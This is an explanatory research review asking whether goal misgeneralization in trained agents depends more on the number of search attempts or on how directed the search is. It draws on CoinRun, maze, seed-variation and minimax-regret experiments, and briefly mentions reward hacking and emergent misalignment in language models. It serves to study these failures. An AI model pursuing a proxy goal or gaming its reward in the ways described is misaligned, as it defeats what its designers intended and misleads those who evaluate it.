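# Does the Number of Attempts or the Quality of the Search Matter More for Goal Misgeneralization?

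## The question, its terms and a small numerical model

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in machine learning in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training reward was correct. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe an imagined case. An agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a point for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same points. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the first agent goes to a door and the second goes just as skilfully to a red object.

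The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, which here is reaching doors. Reaching red things is a proxy goal, a different goal that earns about the same score in training but outside training can achieve less of what the designer wanted. These terms also apply to natural selection, which has no designer, if we treat reproductive success as the intended goal.

Training is a search through possible agents, and searches differ in at least two ways that could affect which agent they produce. A search may generate many candidates at random and keep those that score well, or it may generate a few and guide each one using what it has learned so far. No single experiment has settled whether many random attempts or a few guided ones are more likely to produce a proxy goal. The question is difficult partly because "more search" can mean either more attempts or better guidance.

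### Why a good score leaves the goal open

Current training methods select agents by what they do on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship between the training score and the agent's own goal in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the agent's parameters (the weights of a neural network), π_θ for its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions), O_base for the training score and O_mesa for the goal the agent pursues. E is an average over situations. The search chooses θ by how well the policy scores. The agent's own goal appears only in the second line, where it produces the policy, so two goals that produce the same policy in training get the same score. The formula makes the idealized assumption that the agent finds the best policy for whatever goal it has, but the conclusion depends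 only on the search selecting agents by their behaviour.

In machine learning, underspecification is the general condition in which several different solutions fit the training data equally well and get equally good scores. More careful labelling does not always remove it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2026)* considers an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct, from labels that are always right. The agent may learn to predict correctness or to predict what a human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different predictions on code that would fool the engineer.

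Selection sometimes cannot separate two goals even when the data could in principle. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. Reward arrives with the light, so the timing shows that the light is what earns it. But an agent that values button presses and an agent that values lamplight press the button equally often, so they earn the same total score, and a search that compares total scores cannot distinguish them.

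When several solutions fit the training data equally well, which one a learning system finds depends largely on its inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They argue that almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the model and the training algorithm favour the proxy. They expect proxies to be easier to learn in many cases, because a proxy can rest on simpler features or yield reward more often. In their best-known demonstration, a game-playing agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin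 had always been in training, instead of to the coin.

Hubinger and colleagues make a more pessimistic argument by counting goals. For each intended goal, there are many others that training cannot distinguish from it, so most agents that do well in training should have one of the others. The premise is sound, but the conclusion about "most agents" assumes that every goal is equally easy to reach. A simple intended goal that training often finds will be more common among agents than a thousand elaborate proxies that training never finds. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* separates how strongly training favours the behaviour a motivation produces from how likely that motivation was to begin with, in rough analogy to Bayesian inference. Training can favour several quite different motivations equally, in which case their prior likelihoods determine which is most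 probable.

### From blind to directed search

An attempt is one candidate that a search produces and scores, such as a mutant, a training run or a sampled answer. A blind search draws new candidates without regard to which changes would raise the score. A directed search uses earlier results or a gradient (the slope of the score with respect to each weight) to choose changes likely to raise it. Search quality is how much better than chance we should expect the next candidate to score, given the information gathered so far. Common training methods fall at different points between blind and fully directed search.

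Random sampling draws whole sets of weights from a fixed distribution, scores each set and keeps the best. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so search quality stays at zero however long the process runs. Best-of-n applies the same procedure to language models by drawing n answers from a model and keeping the one that scores highest.

Mutation with selection comes next. Each mutation changes the weights in a random direction, but it starts from a parent that has already scored well, so the average mutant does much better than a random set of weights.

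Evolution strategies give the search a direction. The algorithm makes many copies of a model, adding random noise to the weights of each. It takes only one number from each copy, its score, and moves the model's weights toward the copies that scored well. Because it averages over all the copies, weighted by score, even the poor ones help show which directions to avoid.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning puts the randomness into the agent's actions instead of its weights. The agent acts and collects reward, and the algorithm computes which weight changes would make the better-rewarded actions more likely. This computation is exact for the network, but the algorithm treats the reward as a black box and can learn about an action only after the agent has tried it.

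Gradient descent is a highly directed search when the loss, the measure of error it reduces, is a known smooth function of the weights. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for every weight, without trying random changes.

These methods are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that mutating a network's weights and accepting mutations according to their effect on the loss is equivalent, for very small mutations, to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaged over many independent runs, this process follows the same path as gradient descent, though it needs many more evaluations. Hubinger and colleagues also class both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as local search, because both move in small steps from where they are. Either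 can miss an excellent solution if every route to it passes through worse ones. Random sampling doesn't have this restriction, which is one reason to expect it to find a different mix of solutions.

One search can also contain another. For example, a researcher may train the same network 50 times and keep the best run, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Each run is a directed search of perhaps millions of steps, while choosing among the runs is a blind search with 50 attempts. A count of attempts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to steps or runs.

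Both kinds of effort can be measured in bits. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power by how many times a search halves the space of candidates. Keeping the best of 1,000 random draws amounts to about 10 bits, and keeping the best of a million to about 20, so a blind search must double its attempts for each further bit. A directed search can gain bits with far fewer attempts. Either search leaves a set of candidates it cannot distinguish, and the goal may vary freely within that set.

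### A wrong goal and a wrong score

Suppose the maze designers award points using a camera that registers any red rectangle as a door. An agent that touches red rectangles is then doing what earns reward, so the fault is in the score. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes specification gaming, which exploits a flaw in the designer's specification, from goal misgeneralization, which can happen when the specification is correct.

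Overoptimization, like the flawed camera, involves a faulty score. It means optimizing an imperfect score so far that the thing it should measure stops improving or declines. Decoupling is a related term for the point at which pursuing a proxy stops producing what the designer intended. It can happen with either fault, because an agent's goal can diverge from the designer's intention, and so can a score that no agent pursues as a goal. If best-of-n sampling selects a language model's answer because it is long, the score is faulty, and the selection is little evidence about any goal the model may have.

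The two faults can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* points out that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the agent may then generalize badly even from that imperfect specification. Separating the two faults in an experiment requires a correct reward for the new situation. If the agent is visibly capable there but would have earned a low training reward, it has learned another goal.

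### What a comparison holds equal

The claim that blind search produces more proxy goals than directed search can't be tested until we choose what to hold equal between the two searches, and the answer depends on that choice.

Equal evaluations means that each search scores the same number of candidates. A directed search then nearly always reaches a higher score than a blind one, and its agents differ in competence as well as in goals. An agent too weak to navigate cannot meet Langosco and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralization. A blind search might therefore look safe only because it produced no capable agents.

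A comparison at equal compute allows each method the same amount of arithmetic. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one. Methods that use only scores skip the backward pass, so they can make more attempts with the same compute. The result may then depend on the hardware and on how well each method is tuned.

A comparison at equal score reached runs both searches until their candidates do equally well in training, then examines what goals those candidates have. This comes closest to isolating the effect of how a search arrives at a solution. However, the blind search may need a great deal of computation to reach the same score, and the comparison does not reflect the higher scores that the directed search would have gone on to reach in practice.

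For language models, researchers can also measure KL divergence, which is how much a model's output probabilities differ from those of another model, usually the same model before optimization. They can then compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence from the original model.

### Ties

A simple example shows how the number of attempts and the quality of the search can have separate effects. Suppose that 30% of the candidates with a full training score have the intended goal and the other 70% have a proxy goal. The 30% is the base rate, the share with the intended goal before anyone applies a test. A blind search draws n of these candidates and picks one at random, since they all score the same. The chosen candidate has a 30% chance of having the intended goal whether n is 1, 10 or 1,000.

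If only one candidate in 1,000 is a full scorer, extra attempts matter for finding one at all. Ten draws succeed about 1% of the time, and 1,000 draws about 63%. The full scorer they find still has a 30% chance of having the intended goal. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes the same situation as an overlap. A powerful search returns only the few candidates that score very well, and some of those have unwanted goals. The overlap shows that a bad outcome is possible, but its probability depends on the share of full scorers that have the intended goal, which is 30% in this model and which the overlap argument does not supply.

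The result changes sharply if the tie is not exact. If a slightly flawed reward scores proxy candidates 1.00 and intended ones 0.99, the intended goal wins only when all n candidates have it. That happens 30% of the time with one attempt and less than 3% with three. If the scores are reversed, the proxy wins only when all n candidates are proxies, which happens 70% of the time with one attempt and less than 3% with ten. More attempts therefore increase the advantage of whichever goal scores higher, however small the difference.

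A directed search may not find full-scoring solutions in their natural proportions, because it stops at the ones it reaches first. For illustration, the share with the intended goal might fall from 30% to 10% if the search usually reaches proxies first, or rise to 60% if it usually reaches the intended solution first. Repeating the search with new random seeds and picking among equal scores does not change that share.

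The path may often run through proxies. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a local search first builds the parts of an agent that are useful without many other parts. An agent that pursues a proxy needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy, and pursuing the intended goal may also require a model of how the proxy relates to that goal. The agent would then become competent at pursuing proxies early and acquire the intended goal later, if ever. They call the argument informal, and it assumes that the agent's computation divides neatly into such parts.

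Experiments show that the route training takes affects the goal an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned a single target and 96 learned two in succession, with three million steps of training for each target. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably, although the algorithm, the targets and the amount of training were the same. The set of training tasks alone therefore does not determine the goal. The results don't show whether a directed search favours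 proxies more than a blind one, because the experiments varied the order of tasks and kept the kind of search constant.

Such differences may not show until deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, stresses that AIs that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on their motivations. It also concedes that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which may shape its motivations more than selection does.

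### Noise

Scores are rarely exact, and the highest of many inexact scores tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if each option's estimated value is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than estimated. With three options of identical true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The excess is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, so it grows more and more slowly as options are added.

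Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof. The winner has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. Its true value is at most that of the truly best option. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the overestimate for the truly best option, which averages zero. The decision may still be sensible. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a parallel paper from 2007, explains that the curse is the overly optimistic estimate attached to the choice.

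In a search among agents or answers, the candidates also differ in true value. Each score is the true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41, the square root of 2. The highest of ten scores averages 1.54 times that, or 2.2. Because true value and error vary equally, each makes up half of a high score on average.

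| Random draws | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

More attempts produce a better candidate, but also a score that overstates its true value by more. The winner of 1,000 draws has about twice the true value of the winner of ten, so the wider gap between score and value doesn't mean that searching harder did harm. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayes' rule, mixing each with a prior expectation, which in this example halves the winner's score.

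True value never falls in the table, so there is no decoupling. For it to fall, the errors would need a different distribution. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the highest scores come mostly from error, and the winner's true value falls back toward the average as the number of draws increases.

A directed search that reaches the same score as a blind search does equally well in this model. If value and error each rise linearly, and equally steeply, with different features of the candidate, each step up the slope of the score adds as much error as value. A gradient method that reaches a score of 4.6 then finds a candidate worth 2.3, the same as the highest-scoring of 1,000 blind draws, and it may need only a handful of steps. With the same number of evaluations, the directed search produces both a higher value and a larger gap between score and value. Real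 scores do not rise linearly, and where errors change more abruptly than values from one candidate to the next, the two searches may not be equally good at the same score.

The kind of error also matters. Scoring the winner again removes the effect of luck in a particular test run, but a reward model that overrates long answers will overrate the same answer every time. An error that affects all candidates equally doesn't harm the choice. Smith and Winkler show why with two equally good options whose estimates are either high or low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, that figure is 50% and the winner's estimate is right on average.

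The optimizer's curse is also smaller when the options truly differ in value, though the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse" (2007)* revises the figures for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

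### Resolution

Exact ties are an extreme case. More often, the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour in rare training episodes. Suppose they differ in one episode in 1,000, and an agent with the proxy goal fails in those episodes. An evaluation of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of including none of them, in which case the agent gets a full score.

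In the next case, a blind search has a fixed budget of 100,000 episodes, again starts from 30% intended and 70% proxy, and tests each candidate on separate episodes.

| Episodes per candidate | Candidates tested | Chance that a proxy candidate passes | Share of full scorers with the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 90% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 37% | 54% |
| 3,000 | 33 | 5% | 90% |

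For the same budget, testing fewer candidates for longer does much better. Testing ten times as many candidates on 100 episodes each would leave the share at 32%. Using the same 100 episodes for every candidate helps a little, because if the set contains a telling episode, it eliminates all the proxy candidates at once. With many candidates, the share is then about 37%.

A directed search meets far more episodes during training, including many telling ones, but it responds to them only as far as they affect the reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that training can still end with a policy that pursues the proxy if telling levels are rare enough. If the total reward in each training level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at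 most 1 in each telling level, so its average loss is no larger than the share of telling levels. If training accepts any policy within some margin of the best possible average reward, and the share of telling levels is smaller than that margin, the proxy policy is acceptable. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this outcome is, which depends on inductive bias.

The experiments in the same paper suggest that the likelihood is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid-world environments and varied the share of telling levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random, agents in two of the environments pursued the proxy until telling levels made up about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough. These thresholds are much higher than resolution alone would explain. When 1% of levels are telling, a test on 1,000 random levels would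 almost certainly expose a proxy agent, yet in two environments ordinary training at that rate still produced one. The directed search settled on the proxy even though the two goals earned different training rewards.

A search can also select its training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that keep returning to the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. For an agent with a proxy goal, these tend to be levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. In a maze where cheese usually lay in the top-left corner, all of these methods produced cheese-seeking agents even when only 1% of levels distinguished the two goals, while ordinary training at that rate produced corner-seeking agents. The methods need a good estimate of the best achievable reward. In the most complex environment, where agents collected keys to open chests,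 one method with a biased estimate did worse than training on random levels.

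## Coin and maze agents trained many times over

The agent that runs past the coin has become the standard example of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it. Game agents like this need so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of them with the same procedure, varying only the randomness, and measure how much the learned goal differs.

### The original experiments

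Langosco and colleagues worked with Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels using PPO, a common form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning.

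The researchers then moved the coin to a random place within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Its skill was intact and the reward was correct in both settings, so the fault was in the goal the agent had learned.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on them. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents miss it much less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further.

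One training run can also produce more than one proxy. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Here the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while the actor learned to move right. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just to the left of it, but the actor went through and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

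The maze experiments varied the kind of proxy. In the first, a mouse earned reward by reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese placed at random inside a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The mice did better as the region grew, but location remained a proxy until the region was quite large, probably because a mouse that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway and loses little reward.

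In the second maze, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed in random positions. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, not counting tests in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. If the designer wanted the mouse to seek lines, this is goal misgeneralization, though nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

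In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues report that these behaviours were consistent across several random seeds. But a small number of seeds may not show every goal that training can produce. If one run in ten produces a different goal, there is a 59% chance that it won't appear in any of five runs.

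### A thousand agents that differ in their seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the yellow-line experiment on a much larger scale. They first found that agents in the original experiment often could not see the line or the gem, and in those levels their behavior revealed little about which they preferred. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which leaves the objects in the largest mazes only a few pixels in size. In a sample of 100 levels, the red line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

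They removed the flaw by using 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends and redrawing the objects in pure colours. These changes also cut the time for one training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train just over 1,000 agents, in one group of 512 and five groups of 100. Agents within each group differed only in their random seed, which changed the network's initial weights and the particular mazes it trained on.

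Each agent faced the same 1,000 new mazes in every test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps on average and a randomly moving one about 96, so they could use the step count to tell an agent with a different goal from one that had lost its skill. They also found that an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so reaching an object first in 80% of mazes counts as a full preference for it.

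The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. When they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several equally skilful agents had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Some agents lost their skill when the line was blue.

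Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this mostly to how computers store colour. A picture has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and earns the same reward each way. Which channel it learns to rely on is arbitrary, but affects its behaviour once the colours change.

To test this explanation, they trained a second group of 100 agents on black backgrounds, where a red line appears only in the red channel and a green line only in the green. Offered one of each, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent that relies on the green channel should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line, because only the gem appears in that channel. The two preferences were correlated as predicted, with the choice between red and green lines accounting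 for 56% of the variation in the choice between the gem and a red line (R² = 0.56).

Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape. Another 100 agents trained on a red line, which appears in a single channel and so should not have been ambiguous. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

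The group of 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels, so there are more ways to solve the same task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested these agents on 11 pairs of objects and looked for outliers. Agent-439 was the only agent to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another agent did worse than random movement when the lines were pure red, green or blue.

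Each preference was measured over 1,000 mazes, so its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, too small for luck in the tests to explain a strong preference. But the researchers found Agent-439 by searching more than 11,000 measurements for anything unusual. Its uniqueness shows that rare goals exist, but is a poor basis for estimating how often a goal specified in advance would turn up.

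If we nevertheless take 1 in 512 as the chance per run, the chance of at least one such agent in n runs is 1 − (511/512)ⁿ.

| Training runs | Chance of at least one such agent | Chance that a randomly chosen run is one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 512 | 63% | 0.2% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 0.2% |

More attempts make it nearly certain that at least one agent will have the rare goal. As in the numerical model, more attempts change the risk of deploying such an agent only if selection among the finished agents favours or disfavours that goal, even slightly.

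The rate is also very uncertain. One case in 512 runs is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. The chance of getting at least one such agent in 100 runs could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to about 66%.

These experiments show that agents with equal training and equal skill can learn different goals. The experiments compare repeated runs of one directed search, so they do not show whether a blind search would produce a different mix of goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their simplified mazes may lack the variety an agent needs to learn anything as general as a preference for shape.

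### Seeds in larger models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had already shown this effect outside mazes, across several domains and kinds of input, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Retraining the same model with a new seed can leave its test score unchanged but alter how well it does on data unlike the training data.

Language models cost far more to train, so comparable experiments are smaller. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in their training loss and were outliers in performance. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the final models by KL divergence and finds that the output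 probabilities of these two also differ widely from those of the rest. A developer could catch such runs by watching the loss, but Agent-439 would pass that kind of check because it was highly capable and differed only in what it pursued.

Larger models may vary less between seeds, at least in their predictions of text. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked models during training that differed only in seed. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. The models also agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. This suggests that seeds matter most where the training data give little guidance, but the finding may not carry over from predicting the next word to pursuing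 a goal in a new situation.

A study on a topic closer to goals suggests the opposite about model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The study covered 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, using several seeds and more than a million responses. Only two models showed emergent misalignment consistently across seeds, and larger models were more susceptible. In a second set of experiments with medical data, the correlation between model size and emergent misalignment was 0.90.

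The length of each run also mattered. In the medical experiments, stopping training early prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Emergent misalignment is not strictly goal misgeneralization, because the fine-tuning data contain bad behaviour. Still, a researcher who fine-tuned a model only once could easily report an effect that a second seed would not reproduce.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer counterpart to the coin. Models were trained on correctly labeled questions whose answer was always option A. They learned to choose by position, and did so even on kinds of questions they had never trained on. Further training on questions without this pattern reversed this behavior, though unevenly.

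### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young found a good deal of regularity, which suggests that seeds don't decide everything and that knowing how an agent was trained can help predict its goal. They first analysed their 108 maze agents, then added others trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. The objects combined four colours with six shapes, and one of the colours and two of the shapes had never belonged to a training goal.

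Brown and Young began by checking whether each agent's choices were consistent with one another. They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's choices and predicted the rest. In 89.7% of cases, excluding near-ties, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often than the other. Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects. However, each prediction was based on the same agent's other choices, so the figure measures how coherent the agents' preferences were, not how far training determined them.

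Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict agents' preferences from training alone. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and one for each shape. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a matrix that expresses how readily the agents learn each feature and how much learning one carries over to another.

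The method then simulates training on these ten numbers. Reward pushes up the value of the training goal g until it reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. When there is no second object in the maze, the result has a simple form:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ_g · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] Sᵀφ_g

The formula accounts for the persistence of early preferences that Brown and Young saw in the agents. Training on a second goal moves w in only one direction, so it leaves in place whatever the first goal added in other directions. The formula also accounts for their finding that an agent that already values red learns little about crosses when trained on a red cross. The size of the move depends on how far the new goal's value is from its target, and the red cross starts out close to the target. A similar effect occurs in animal conditioning, where an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little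 about a tone added later.

With 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted 87.7% of clear preferences, or 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training goal scored 77.3% and 71.7%. A version that used both goals but not their order was nearly as accurate as the full method, at 87.1% and 78.6%. Reversing the order can change an individual agent considerably, but order explains little of the variation across the whole set. These accuracies are for the data used in fitting, though the method's error was only about 1% higher on training histories left out of the fitting.

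Shape generally outweighed colour. The fitted model gives a cross a strength of 8.9 and a ring and a plus sign 6.1 each, against 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. But a diamond scores only 3.5, less than red or blue. The formula implies that an agent trained on a red cross would choose a blue cross over a red diamond about 82% of the time, while an agent trained on a red diamond would slightly prefer a red cross to a blue diamond, by 55% to 45%. Brown and Young likewise observed that their agent trained on a red cross went mainly by shape, and the one trained on a red diamond went mainly by colour.

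### Why the two studies differ on colour and shape

Brown and Young link the strong influence of shape on their agents' choices to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used convolutional networks and found that colour channels mostly determined their agents' choices.

The colours are one likely reason. Yellow occupies two channels, so an agent trained on a yellow line could learn to rely on either of them, and the tests with red and green lines showed which one it used. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each occupy a single channel, which removes that ambiguity. A red line also keeps half of the yellow line's signal, so switching from yellow to red isn't a clean change of colour.

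The studies also used different shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared one line with one gem, while Brown and Young averaged their results over training goals with four shapes, including the very prominent cross. If Brown and Young had trained only on diamonds, they might have concluded that colour matters more. Image size could account for the original preference for the gem, because Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes left only two or three pixels per square. It explains less about the two later studies, whose squares were about 13 and 16 pixels wide. Those two studies also differ in network design, backgrounds and length of training, so neither can show which difference is decisive.

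Seeds can matter even though training predicts preferences, if seeds mainly decide between proxies that are about equally easy to learn. A yellow line is visible in both the red and green channels, so different runs settle on different channels. A cross stands out more than most colours, so most runs would favour it. Brown and Young trained one agent with a single seed for each training history, and rely on the large number of similar histories instead of repeated runs. Some of the preferences their method gets wrong may therefore be due to the seed, and repeating each training history with many seeds would show how many.

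### Directed search for training levels

In all of these experiments, the search for an agent was directed, but the levels it trained on came from random draws. Abdel Sadek and colleagues directed the choice of levels as well. Their methods select for regret, the agent's shortfall from the best achievable result. For a policy π in a level L, with V for the expected return:

G(π; L) = max over π′ of V(π′; L) − V(π; L)

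Suppose a mouse can reach the cheese in ten steps, which earns about 0.99 because each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.1%. A mouse that goes to an empty corner instead and never finds the cheese earns 0, so its regret is 0.99. If the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse has no regret. A search for high regret therefore finds levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour, even if nobody knows what the proxy is.

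Training for minimax regret means making the agent's worst-case regret as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this rules out goal misgeneralization within the available levels. An agent that can see the whole level could act optimally in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of zero therefore loses at most that margin on any mix of levels, even if those levels were rare in training. Ordinary training, which averages over levels, does not guarantee this.

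The experiments compared random sampling of levels with two regret-based methods. The simpler method, prioritized level replay, draws random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. ACCEL thus applies mutation and selection to levels instead of agents. In the main experiments, the edits could produce more telling levels from those already found, but could not turn an ordinary level into a telling one.

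Every method trained the agent for 200 million steps in the two cheese mazes and 400 million in the game with keys and chests. In the cheese mazes, that is roughly 1.6 million randomly drawn levels. When 1% of them were telling, random sampling gave the agent about 16,000 telling levels, but in the corner maze the agent still learned to go to the corner. ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, provided it had the exact value of the best achievable return. The lowest share was 1 in 100,000, or about 16 telling levels in 1.6 million random draws.

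The regret-based methods used more compute than random sampling for the same number of training steps, because they need extra play to evaluate levels. A run in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes with these methods and 40 minutes with random sampling. To test whether longer training would close the gap, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran random sampling for up to 1.5 billion steps, or about five hours at the speeds they report, in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. When the cheese and dish were apart in one level in 1,000, the longer training gradually eliminated the failure. When such levels were rarer, random sampling still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps. This comparison used three seeds for each setting.

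The dish maze also shows that the way a task is presented can easily favour a proxy. In the main experiments, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one copy of each, even random sampling produced fairly robust cheese-seekers when only a small share of levels were telling. The extra copies made random sampling much more prone to failure but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

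The success of a directed search for levels depends on the measure used to choose them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In the corner maze, about 80% of the levels chosen this way were impossible because the cheese was walled off, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. Without a solver for each game, regret has to be estimated. The standard estimate treats the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best achievable. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom did well by chance in levels that reveal a misgeneralized goal, so the estimate was too low and the search passed over those levels. This error affected ACCEL more than the simpler replay method.

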